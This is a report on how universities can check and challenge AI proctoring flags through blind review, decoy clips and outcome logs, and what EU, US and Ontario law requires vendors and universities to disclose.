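Hiding the score does little good if the reviewer knows that every clip in the queue was flagged. Adding unflagged clips from the same questions solves this and gives the university a comparison. If reviewers call 15 of 100 flagged clips and 12 of 100 unflagged clips suspicious, the flag hardly separates clips that worry reviewers from clips that don't. If they call only one of the unflagged clips suspicious, the flag separates them much better. These are still the reviewers' opinions, which could be wrong about both sets.

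*AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* proposes a related test, which would start by collecting every moment marked by a proctor working alone, by the software, or by a proctor using the software. Several other proctors would then judge those moments without seeing the gaze plot, and their majority view would serve as the reference. This would reveal many false alarms, but nobody would check moments that all three had missed. Adding random unmarked clips would help find some of them. When the paper appeared in 2024, 11 proctors had tried the tool on 300 sessions and liked it, but the accuracy test had not yet been run.

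Reviewing 100 extra clips at two minutes each would take three hours and 20 minutes. Reviewers would also have to watch students whom nobody suspects, which intrudes on those students' privacy. Using short clips without names would reduce the intrusion, though an instructor may still recognise her own students.

### A second reviewer and a log of outcomes

A second reviewer can catch mistakes if she doesn't know what the first one decided. If each wrongly upholds 10% of flags on honest students and their mistakes are independent, both will uphold only 1%. The true figure will probably be higher, because they may both misread the same ambiguous glance. Requiring both reviewers to agree also lets more cheats go. If each independently recognises 80% of cheats, both will recognise only 64%.

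A university can save time by giving a second reviewer only the cases that the first would uphold, plus a few that she would clear so that the second cannot guess her verdict. Belzak and colleagues found that proctors tend to be harder on test takers of nationalities other than their own, so it is sensible to choose two reviewers from different backgrounds. Duolingo has several proctors judge the same test taker. It says that, by one measure, the variation in their decisions about looking away has fallen by more than half, but agreement between proctors does not show that their decisions are accurate.

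Recording outcomes would let a university learn from its own cases. For each flag, the log should contain the trigger, the settings, the software version, both verdicts, the evidence and the result of any appeal. If reviewers find clear innocent explanations for 60 "missing" flags in a row, probably fewer than 5% of all such flags point to cheating. One instructor may need years to collect 60 comparable flags, but a department could collect them in a term. The department would have to start counting again after a major software update.

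The log cannot be used to calculate the true error rate if reviewers clear students simply because the video is inconclusive. Those cases need a separate category, because counting them as false positives would make the software look less accurate than it is, and counting them as suspicious would make it look more accurate.

### Requiring evidence beyond the flag

An instructor should open a cheating case only with evidence that the flag doesn't already contain, such as a visible phone, a web page with the answer or a voice dictating it. Otherwise, the instructor counts the same evidence twice. SmarterProctoring's *Understanding automated proctoring annotations* gives the milder advice that a single annotation is not always a red flag and that reviewers should look at the surrounding activity before they act.

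If the recording is inconclusive, the instructor could ask the student to solve a variation of the flagged question. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) reports that workshop participants recommended including a new task in oral assessments, such as changing a program on the spot, because students can rehearse an explanation of work they have already submitted. If the student solves the variation easily, the instructor has a good reason to drop the case. Failure is weaker evidence, because the student may be nervous or have forgotten the material since the exam.

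This rule will let some cheats keep their marks. If a student read hidden notes and the recording shows only lowered eyes, the university may never find more evidence. But without the rule, an honest student whose recording looked the same would have no way to clear herself.

### Cheats and trade secrets

Vendors can reasonably worry that disclosure would help students cheat. A student who knows the software flags an absence after 20 seconds can leave to check a phone for 15. Partly for this reason, Coghlan and colleagues accept that universities need not tell students everything in advance, but they insist that the evidence behind an accusation must be transparent.

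Naming the triggers is much less risky. The University of Iowa College of Pharmacy's *What is a Flag?* tells students that the software monitors eye movements, body movements, sounds and objects in view, and explains how to avoid flags. Respondus publishes similar advice about hats, lighting and camera angles. Such advice helps honest students at least as much as cheats, who could guess most of it.

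Reviewers and auditors can keep exact thresholds confidential. An accused student needs the clip and the reason for the flag, for example that the software found no face for 34 seconds starting at 10:23. She can usually respond without knowing that the limit was 20 seconds. If she claims that the software misapplied its threshold, an independent person can check it for her. A vendor could also vary the limit between exams and record the value used each time, so that students could not rely on an old number.

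The trade-secret objection is strongest for code, trained models and training data, which a competitor could copy. It is weak for error rates, because knowing that 38 in 100 flags are wrong in dim rooms does not help a competitor build a better detector, though it may help them win customers. Respondus has published a detailed example of a scoring system in its patent, so at least some vendors can disclose a good deal about how a score might work.

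AI Cards describes a summary that omits sensitive details and a fuller, machine-readable version that can hold them. As a practical compromise, a proctoring vendor could publish the summary, give universities the error rates, and let an auditor examine the rest under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would need to publish the method and main results, since an unpublished study did little to help VU Amsterdam.

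Without such access, independent testing is slower and more expensive. Burgess and colleagues reverse-engineered four exam programs used by US law schools and state licensing bodies to examine their security, privacy and fairness. A determined cheat might do the same, so secrecy is not a reliable defence against cheating.

### What disclosure cannot fix

Longer flag records take longer to read, and one extra minute per flag adds six hours and 40 minutes across 80 sessions with five flags each. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* reports that workshop participants found AI flagging followed by human review had already increased their workload. Research cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggests that workload affects how people respond to automated advice, so a university that lengthens records without giving reviewers more time may get quicker decisions based on the first line. Switching off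 detectors with poor error rates would save more time than explaining their flags better.

Better records also won't help reviewers find cheating that the software never flags, and published error rates won't cover every student. A vendor may have thousands of recordings made in dim rooms but only two recordings of students with a particular tic disorder. If a student with that disorder is flagged, the reviewer has to rely on what the student says about her condition and how she behaves in the rest of the recording.

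The proctoring records cannot show what is outside the camera's view, even if the software times a glance precisely. The university would need a second camera or a supervised room to tell whether a student was looking at permitted notes or a hidden phone.

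## What the law requires vendors and universities to disclose

A university can change how its staff review recordings, but it depends on the vendor for thresholds and error rates. European Union law will require vendors to supply some of this information from December 2027, though for products already on the market the duty may start later or never apply. In the United States and Canada, students have some rights over their recordings, but no general law requires a proctoring vendor to disclose how often its flags are wrong.

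### Which software the AI Act covers

Most of the detailed duties in the EU's AI Act concern systems it classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which supplies the system, from the deployer, which uses it. In proctoring, these are usually the vendor and the university. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 3(d) covers AI systems intended to monitor and detect prohibited behaviour of students during tests.

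The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this point broadly, to cover exams taken at home or in a hall and software that analyses the student live or afterwards. The software must monitor and detect, so a webcam recording with no detector would not be covered. The test must also count towards a grade or another evaluation.

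Point 3(d) does not cover software that checks homework for plagiarism, because students do that work unsupervised. The same reasoning would exclude most AI-writing detectors.

It is less clear whether point 3(d) covers licensing exams. It concerns education and vocational training institutions, which the Commission takes to include private colleges and adult education. A professional body that examines candidates without teaching them does not obviously fit. Software that monitors job applicants during tests, as HackerRank's does, would fit better in the separate employment category.

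The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) for consultation on 19 May 2026, and its page for the guidelines lists only draft versions. The draft is not binding, and a final version would not be either. The introductory part states that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

### Can software that "only flags" be exempt?

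Article 6(3) lets a vendor exempt a listed system that meets one of four conditions, all of which describe systems that do not materially influence a decision. A proctoring vendor might expect to qualify because it leaves the decision to an educator.

In its draft, the Commission rejects the general argument that human review keeps a system off the high-risk list. Whether a use is on the list depends on the task the software performs, so a vendor cannot exempt a system simply by requiring a person to check it.

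| Condition for exemption | Does automated flagging meet it? |
|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Unlikely, because the Commission excludes systems that score or rank |
| Improving a completed human activity | No, because the software flags the session before anyone reviews it |
| Detecting patterns in earlier human decisions | No, because the software assesses students |
| Preparatory task | Unlikely, if the output evaluates a particular student |

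The vendor's best argument is that its product performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching, the Act's own examples. A product that listed "no face from 10:23 to 10:24", without a colour or a score, would look a lot like an index to the recording. But under the draft, only general information counts as preparatory, and a specific evaluation of the case does not. Respondus's Review Priority and Proctorio's suspicion level are much closer to an evaluation.

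A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or behaviour, and a system that produces suspicion scores appears to do this. A vendor cannot get the exemption by splitting the product into a harmless detector and a separate scoring tool, because the Commission assesses connected components together.

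Two examples in the draft are more favourable to vendors. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page on its AI Act help desk, repeats both. In one, a human proctor notices a student looking away or typing oddly and uses an AI system to check the suspicion. The system reports that her behaviour is consistent with cheating, and the proctor may open an investigation. The Commission would exempt this system because it improves a human activity that is already complete.

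That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. Elsewhere the Commission says that an "improvement" must not change the rights or legal position of the person affected, and a report that leads from a proctor's hunch to an investigation could easily do so. The system also seems to profile the student. The exemption would remove safeguards where confirmation bias is especially likely, because the proctor already suspects the student.

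The other example is an identity check that compares the student with her ID while a human proctor decides whether she may continue. By contrast, a camera check that keeps a student out of the exam until it detects her face makes that decision automatically, at least until a support agent overrides it.

Vendors decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption, but they must register the system in an EU database and document their assessment, which national authorities can ask to see. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, simplified the registration but kept these duties. A university could reasonably ask for the same assessment before it signs a contract.

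### What the vendor must tell the university

A high-risk system must come with instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13*, part of its online edition of the Act, lists what they must contain. For a reviewer, the most useful items are:

- the expected accuracy, how the vendor measured it, and known circumstances that affect it, which for a face detector would include dim light
- performance for specific groups of people, "when appropriate"
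- information that helps the university interpret the output, where applicable
- changes to the system that the vendor planned in advance
- an explanation of how to collect and read the logs, where relevant

Disclosure under Article 13 would be a clear improvement on current practice, but vendors would have a lot of freedom because the article does not specify which measure of accuracy to use. A vendor could publish one overall percentage and leave out the false-positive rate. A university could reasonably object that the system must also be transparent enough for the university to interpret its output, which is hard without that rate.

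The words "when appropriate" are also open to interpretation. After the Louisville study, a vendor would struggle to justify omitting results by skin tone, but it may have no results to report for a rare disability. The 2026 amendment makes testing across groups easier by letting vendors and universities process sensitive data, such as racial origin or health, to detect bias. This is allowed only under strict conditions and when other data would not be enough. Universities can choose not to use this permission, even if their reason is to avoid finding a disparity.

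Article 13 of the EU AI Act does not expressly require vendors to disclose the exact threshold that triggers a flag or how much the flag counts toward a score. The vendor's instructions for use go to the university, which has no duty under Article 13 to show them to an accused student. The university could also receive better information than it does now and still not pass it on to the instructor who reviews the flags.

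### What a reviewer must be able to do

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which covers human oversight, the vendor must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias. This gives instructors grounds to demand a plain description of each trigger and a review screen that makes it easy to dismiss a flag.

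However, making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy. Duolingo's proctors upheld many fake alerts despite instructions to treat alerts as preliminary. A vendor could display a warning about the bias above every red bar without making reviewers more accurate.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether required oversight is effective. An inspector can check that an override button exists, but that doesn't show whether reviewers use it when they should. Adding fake flags to clean recordings, as Duolingo did, would be a more useful test.

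Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance, for example by their faces. An instructor can therefore review a proctoring flag alone.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the university's own duties. The university must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A university that gives an instructor 80 flagged sessions and no time to watch them would arguably breach this duty, although the Act sets no minimum review time. The university must also monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that normal use puts people's fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the vendor and the authorities and stop using the system.

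Universities must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. This helps with most appeals. But VU Amsterdam took seven months to deal with Robin Pocornie's complaint, so a university that kept logs only for the minimum period could delete them before answering a similar complaint. The logs also do not have to include the webcam recording, which is often what a student most needs.

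### What a student can find out

Under Article 26, a university that uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about students must tell them they are subject to it. The notice doesn't have to explain how the software produces flags, so a student might not learn that it could mark her as "missing" if she puts a hand on her chin.

Article 86 gives students a right to more information, but only after a decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* describes a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on the system's output and has a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A failed course would probably be significant enough, but a flag that an instructor dismissed would not be.

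The right in Article 86 applies even when the decision is not fully automated, so an instructor's involvement does not remove it. An instructor might argue that she based her finding on the video and used the flag only to find the right minute. The student could reply that she would never have opened the recording without the flag. Article 86 doesn't settle how closely the decision must depend on the system's output.

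*Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), includes a model request under Article 86 that a student could adapt. It would help to ask which event triggered the flag, whether the reviewer watched the full recording, and what evidence other than the flag supported the finding. Because the Article 86 right applies only once a decision has been made, the student may get the answers in time for an appeal but too late for the first hearing.

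### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also clarified how older products are treated.

| Product | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| First placed on the EU market on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
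| On the market earlier, with a significant design change after that date | From the change |
| On the market earlier, unchanged, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| On the market earlier, unchanged, for other customers | No fixed date |

Whether the duties apply depends on when the vendor first sold that type and model in the EU. A private university that signs its first contract in 2029 could therefore receive a product that the duties do not cover. State universities may be able to rely on the 2030 deadline if they count as public authorities.

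Much will depend on what counts as a significant design change. Respondus replaced its computer vision engine in 2023, and a similar replacement in 2028 would probably count, but raising a time limit from 20 seconds to 25 might not. The rule also gives vendors a reason to keep an old detector longer, even if a new one would make fewer mistakes on darker skin.

It is unclear whether students are already entitled to an explanation under Article 86. The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026. Read literally, the Act already gives students this right. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. The exception for older products also covers the whole Act, including Article 86.

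Two rules already apply. Universities and vendors must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the amended Article 4 does not require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has also banned systems, including older products, that infer emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A vendor may not sell universities software that marks a student as "nervous" because of her face or voice. Software that only detects that she looked away does not infer an emotion, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices treat eye tracking in online exams as permissible.

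### When a decision is automated under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. Under it, a student can request a copy of her personal data, and the university must normally provide it within a month. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. A webcam recording of her and the flags attached to it should also qualify, though the university may have to obscure other people in the recording.

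National authorities have applied the GDPR to proctoring. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Bocconi University €200,000 over its use of Respondus. It found, among other failings, that the university had not properly informed students and had no valid legal basis for processing their biometric data.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. When vendors claim that an educator always decides, they are therefore also claiming that Article 22 does not apply.

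The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling (December 2023) made it harder for a company to argue that it only supplies a score and someone else makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a credit score for a woman whose loan application a lender then refused. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, there may have been no company that had to explain the score, because Article 22 of the GDPR would not have applied to SCHUFA and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

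Proctoring is similar in that a vendor calculates a rating and a university decides what to do with it. A university that failed nearly everyone with a High rating would struggle to distinguish its case from *SCHUFA*. At most universities, though, a flag leads less directly to a penalty. After California's online bar exam, for instance, the State Bar upheld violations against very few of the people the software had flagged. Another difference is that proctoring vendors usually process data on the university's behalf, so the duty to answer a student would fall mainly on the university.

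A system can also make an automated decision before any reviewer is involved. If software refuses a student entry or ends her exam, and she fails because of it, that decision was automated even if someone later reviews her flags.

### When a reviewer's sign-off is real

European data protection authorities said in guidelines from 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 with a token human step. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their role little more than symbolic.

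Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. California's privacy agency adopted more specific rules in 2025, which require a human reviewer to know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

An instructor who enters a zero after seeing only a red bar fails all of these tests. She would almost certainly pass if she watched the recording, checked whether the exam allowed scratch paper, asked the student for an explanation and wrote down her reasons.

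The hard case arises when an instructor carefully watches the flagged clip, sees only a student looking down, and upholds the flag because the software rated the session High. She has authority and has spent time on the case, but she relied on the rating to reach a conclusion that the video alone could not support. Under *SCHUFA*, the student could plausibly argue that the instructor drew strongly on the score. The university could reply that she considered the recording and was free to disagree. The EU Court has not settled this point for proctoring.

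The share of flags that reviewers uphold is useful but inconclusive evidence of whether they judge cases independently. Reviewers who uphold 90% of flags may be deferring to the software, or the software may be accurate. A university would have a better defence if its reviewers recorded a first verdict before seeing the software's score and rejected most of the fake flags planted in a test.

### How much the university must explain

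The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions under Article 22. The EU Court interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), where a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result.

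A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because the student might not understand it. The Court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. In the example from Respondus's patent, the university could tell the student that her session would have been rated Medium instead of High if her internet connection had not failed. She could then support her explanation with a record from her internet provider.

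A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A student could use this process to have a disputed threshold checked.

The more seriously a human reviews the flag, the less likely Article 22 is to apply, and the weaker the student's claim to an explanation of the software. But a detector that fails in dim light can still mislead a careful reviewer. Article 86 of the AI Act could partly fill this gap in protection because it also covers decisions in which people take part.

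Opinions differ on how much Article 86 will achieve. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge an unfair or wrong decision without knowing the reasons for it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published the more sceptical view that the right may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. That overlap is small for students whose instructors actually reviewed the flag, so Article 86 could matter most to them.

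### A complaint and a privacy law in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 13 or Article 22. In December 2020 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, therefore used consumer protection law to complain to the attorney general of the District of Columbia about Respondus, ProctorU, Proctorio, Examity and Honorlock. EPIC alleged that the companies collected too much personal data and that their use of secret algorithms to identify supposed cheating was an unfair practice.

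The attorney general does not appear to have taken any public action against the companies in response. EPIC's complaint therefore set no precedent on whether a vendor must reveal how its flags work. ProctorU stopped selling fully automated proctoring the following year, but it gave the lack of human review as a reason, so the complaint may have had little to do with the decision.

California passed the Student Test Taker Privacy Protection Act in 2022, and it took effect in January 2023. The law generally bars proctoring companies from collecting, keeping, using or sharing more personal information than they need to provide the service. This protects students' privacy but doesn't help an instructor interpret a flag. It could also discourage a vendor from keeping the recordings it would need to measure its errors, unless such testing counts as part of the service.

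California's 2025 rules on automated decisions come closer to what a student needs. From January 2027, businesses that already use automated technology for certain significant decisions must give notice and, on request, explain the technology's logic. These decisions include awarding credentials and suspending or expelling students. But the rules apply only to businesses, and only to those above certain thresholds, so public and most non-profit universities aren't covered. The rules also don't apply if a person is genuinely involved in the decision.

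FERPA, the US federal law on education records, requires universities that receive federal education funding to let students inspect their records within 45 days of a request. A recording that the university or its vendor keeps for a cheating case should normally count as one of these records. If a student has ten days to appeal, the deadline may pass before she sees the recording.

### The Ontario commissioner's report on McMaster University

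Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner examined McMaster University's use of Respondus after a student complained, and published the findings in February 2024. The commissioner accepted that a university may supervise online exams and collect personal information to do so. But McMaster had not given students adequate notice, and its contract did not protect their information well enough. Respondus was also using the information to improve its own products, which the commissioner considered unjustified without students' consent.

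The report's advice on AI went beyond the province's privacy law. It recommended that McMaster assess the algorithm's risks, consult the people affected and strengthen human oversight. These recommendations are sensible, but they don't give a reviewer a right to see Respondus's error rates.

Since July 2025, Ontario has required public institutions, including universities, to assess privacy risks before they collect personal information. Such an assessment might cover where Respondus stores a video but not how often the software wrongly reports a student missing. Another statute, passed in 2024, allows the province to require public bodies to disclose and oversee their use of AI, but the details depend on regulations.

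### What the law requires, and from when

The table compares these rules with what a reviewer or an accused student needs. The AI Act dates apply to new products, but older ones may have until 2030 or longer.

| Information or safeguard | European Union | United States | Ontario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | No general duty | No general duty |
| Accuracy for specific groups | AI Act, "when appropriate", from 2 December 2027 | No general duty | No general duty |
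| Exact threshold and measured value | No express duty | No general duty | No general duty |
| Trained reviewer with authority | AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | No general duty | Recommended to McMaster in 2024 |
| Student's access to the recording and flags | GDPR, since 2018 | FERPA, since the 1970s | Provincial access law, already in force |
| Explanation of the software's role | GDPR for automated decisions, since 2018; AI Act more widely, start date unclear | Some California businesses, from January 2027 | No specific duty |

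Students already have a stronger legal claim to their exam recordings than reviewers have to the software's error rates. Until the AI Act's duties apply, a university that wants those rates has to require them in its contract with the vendor.
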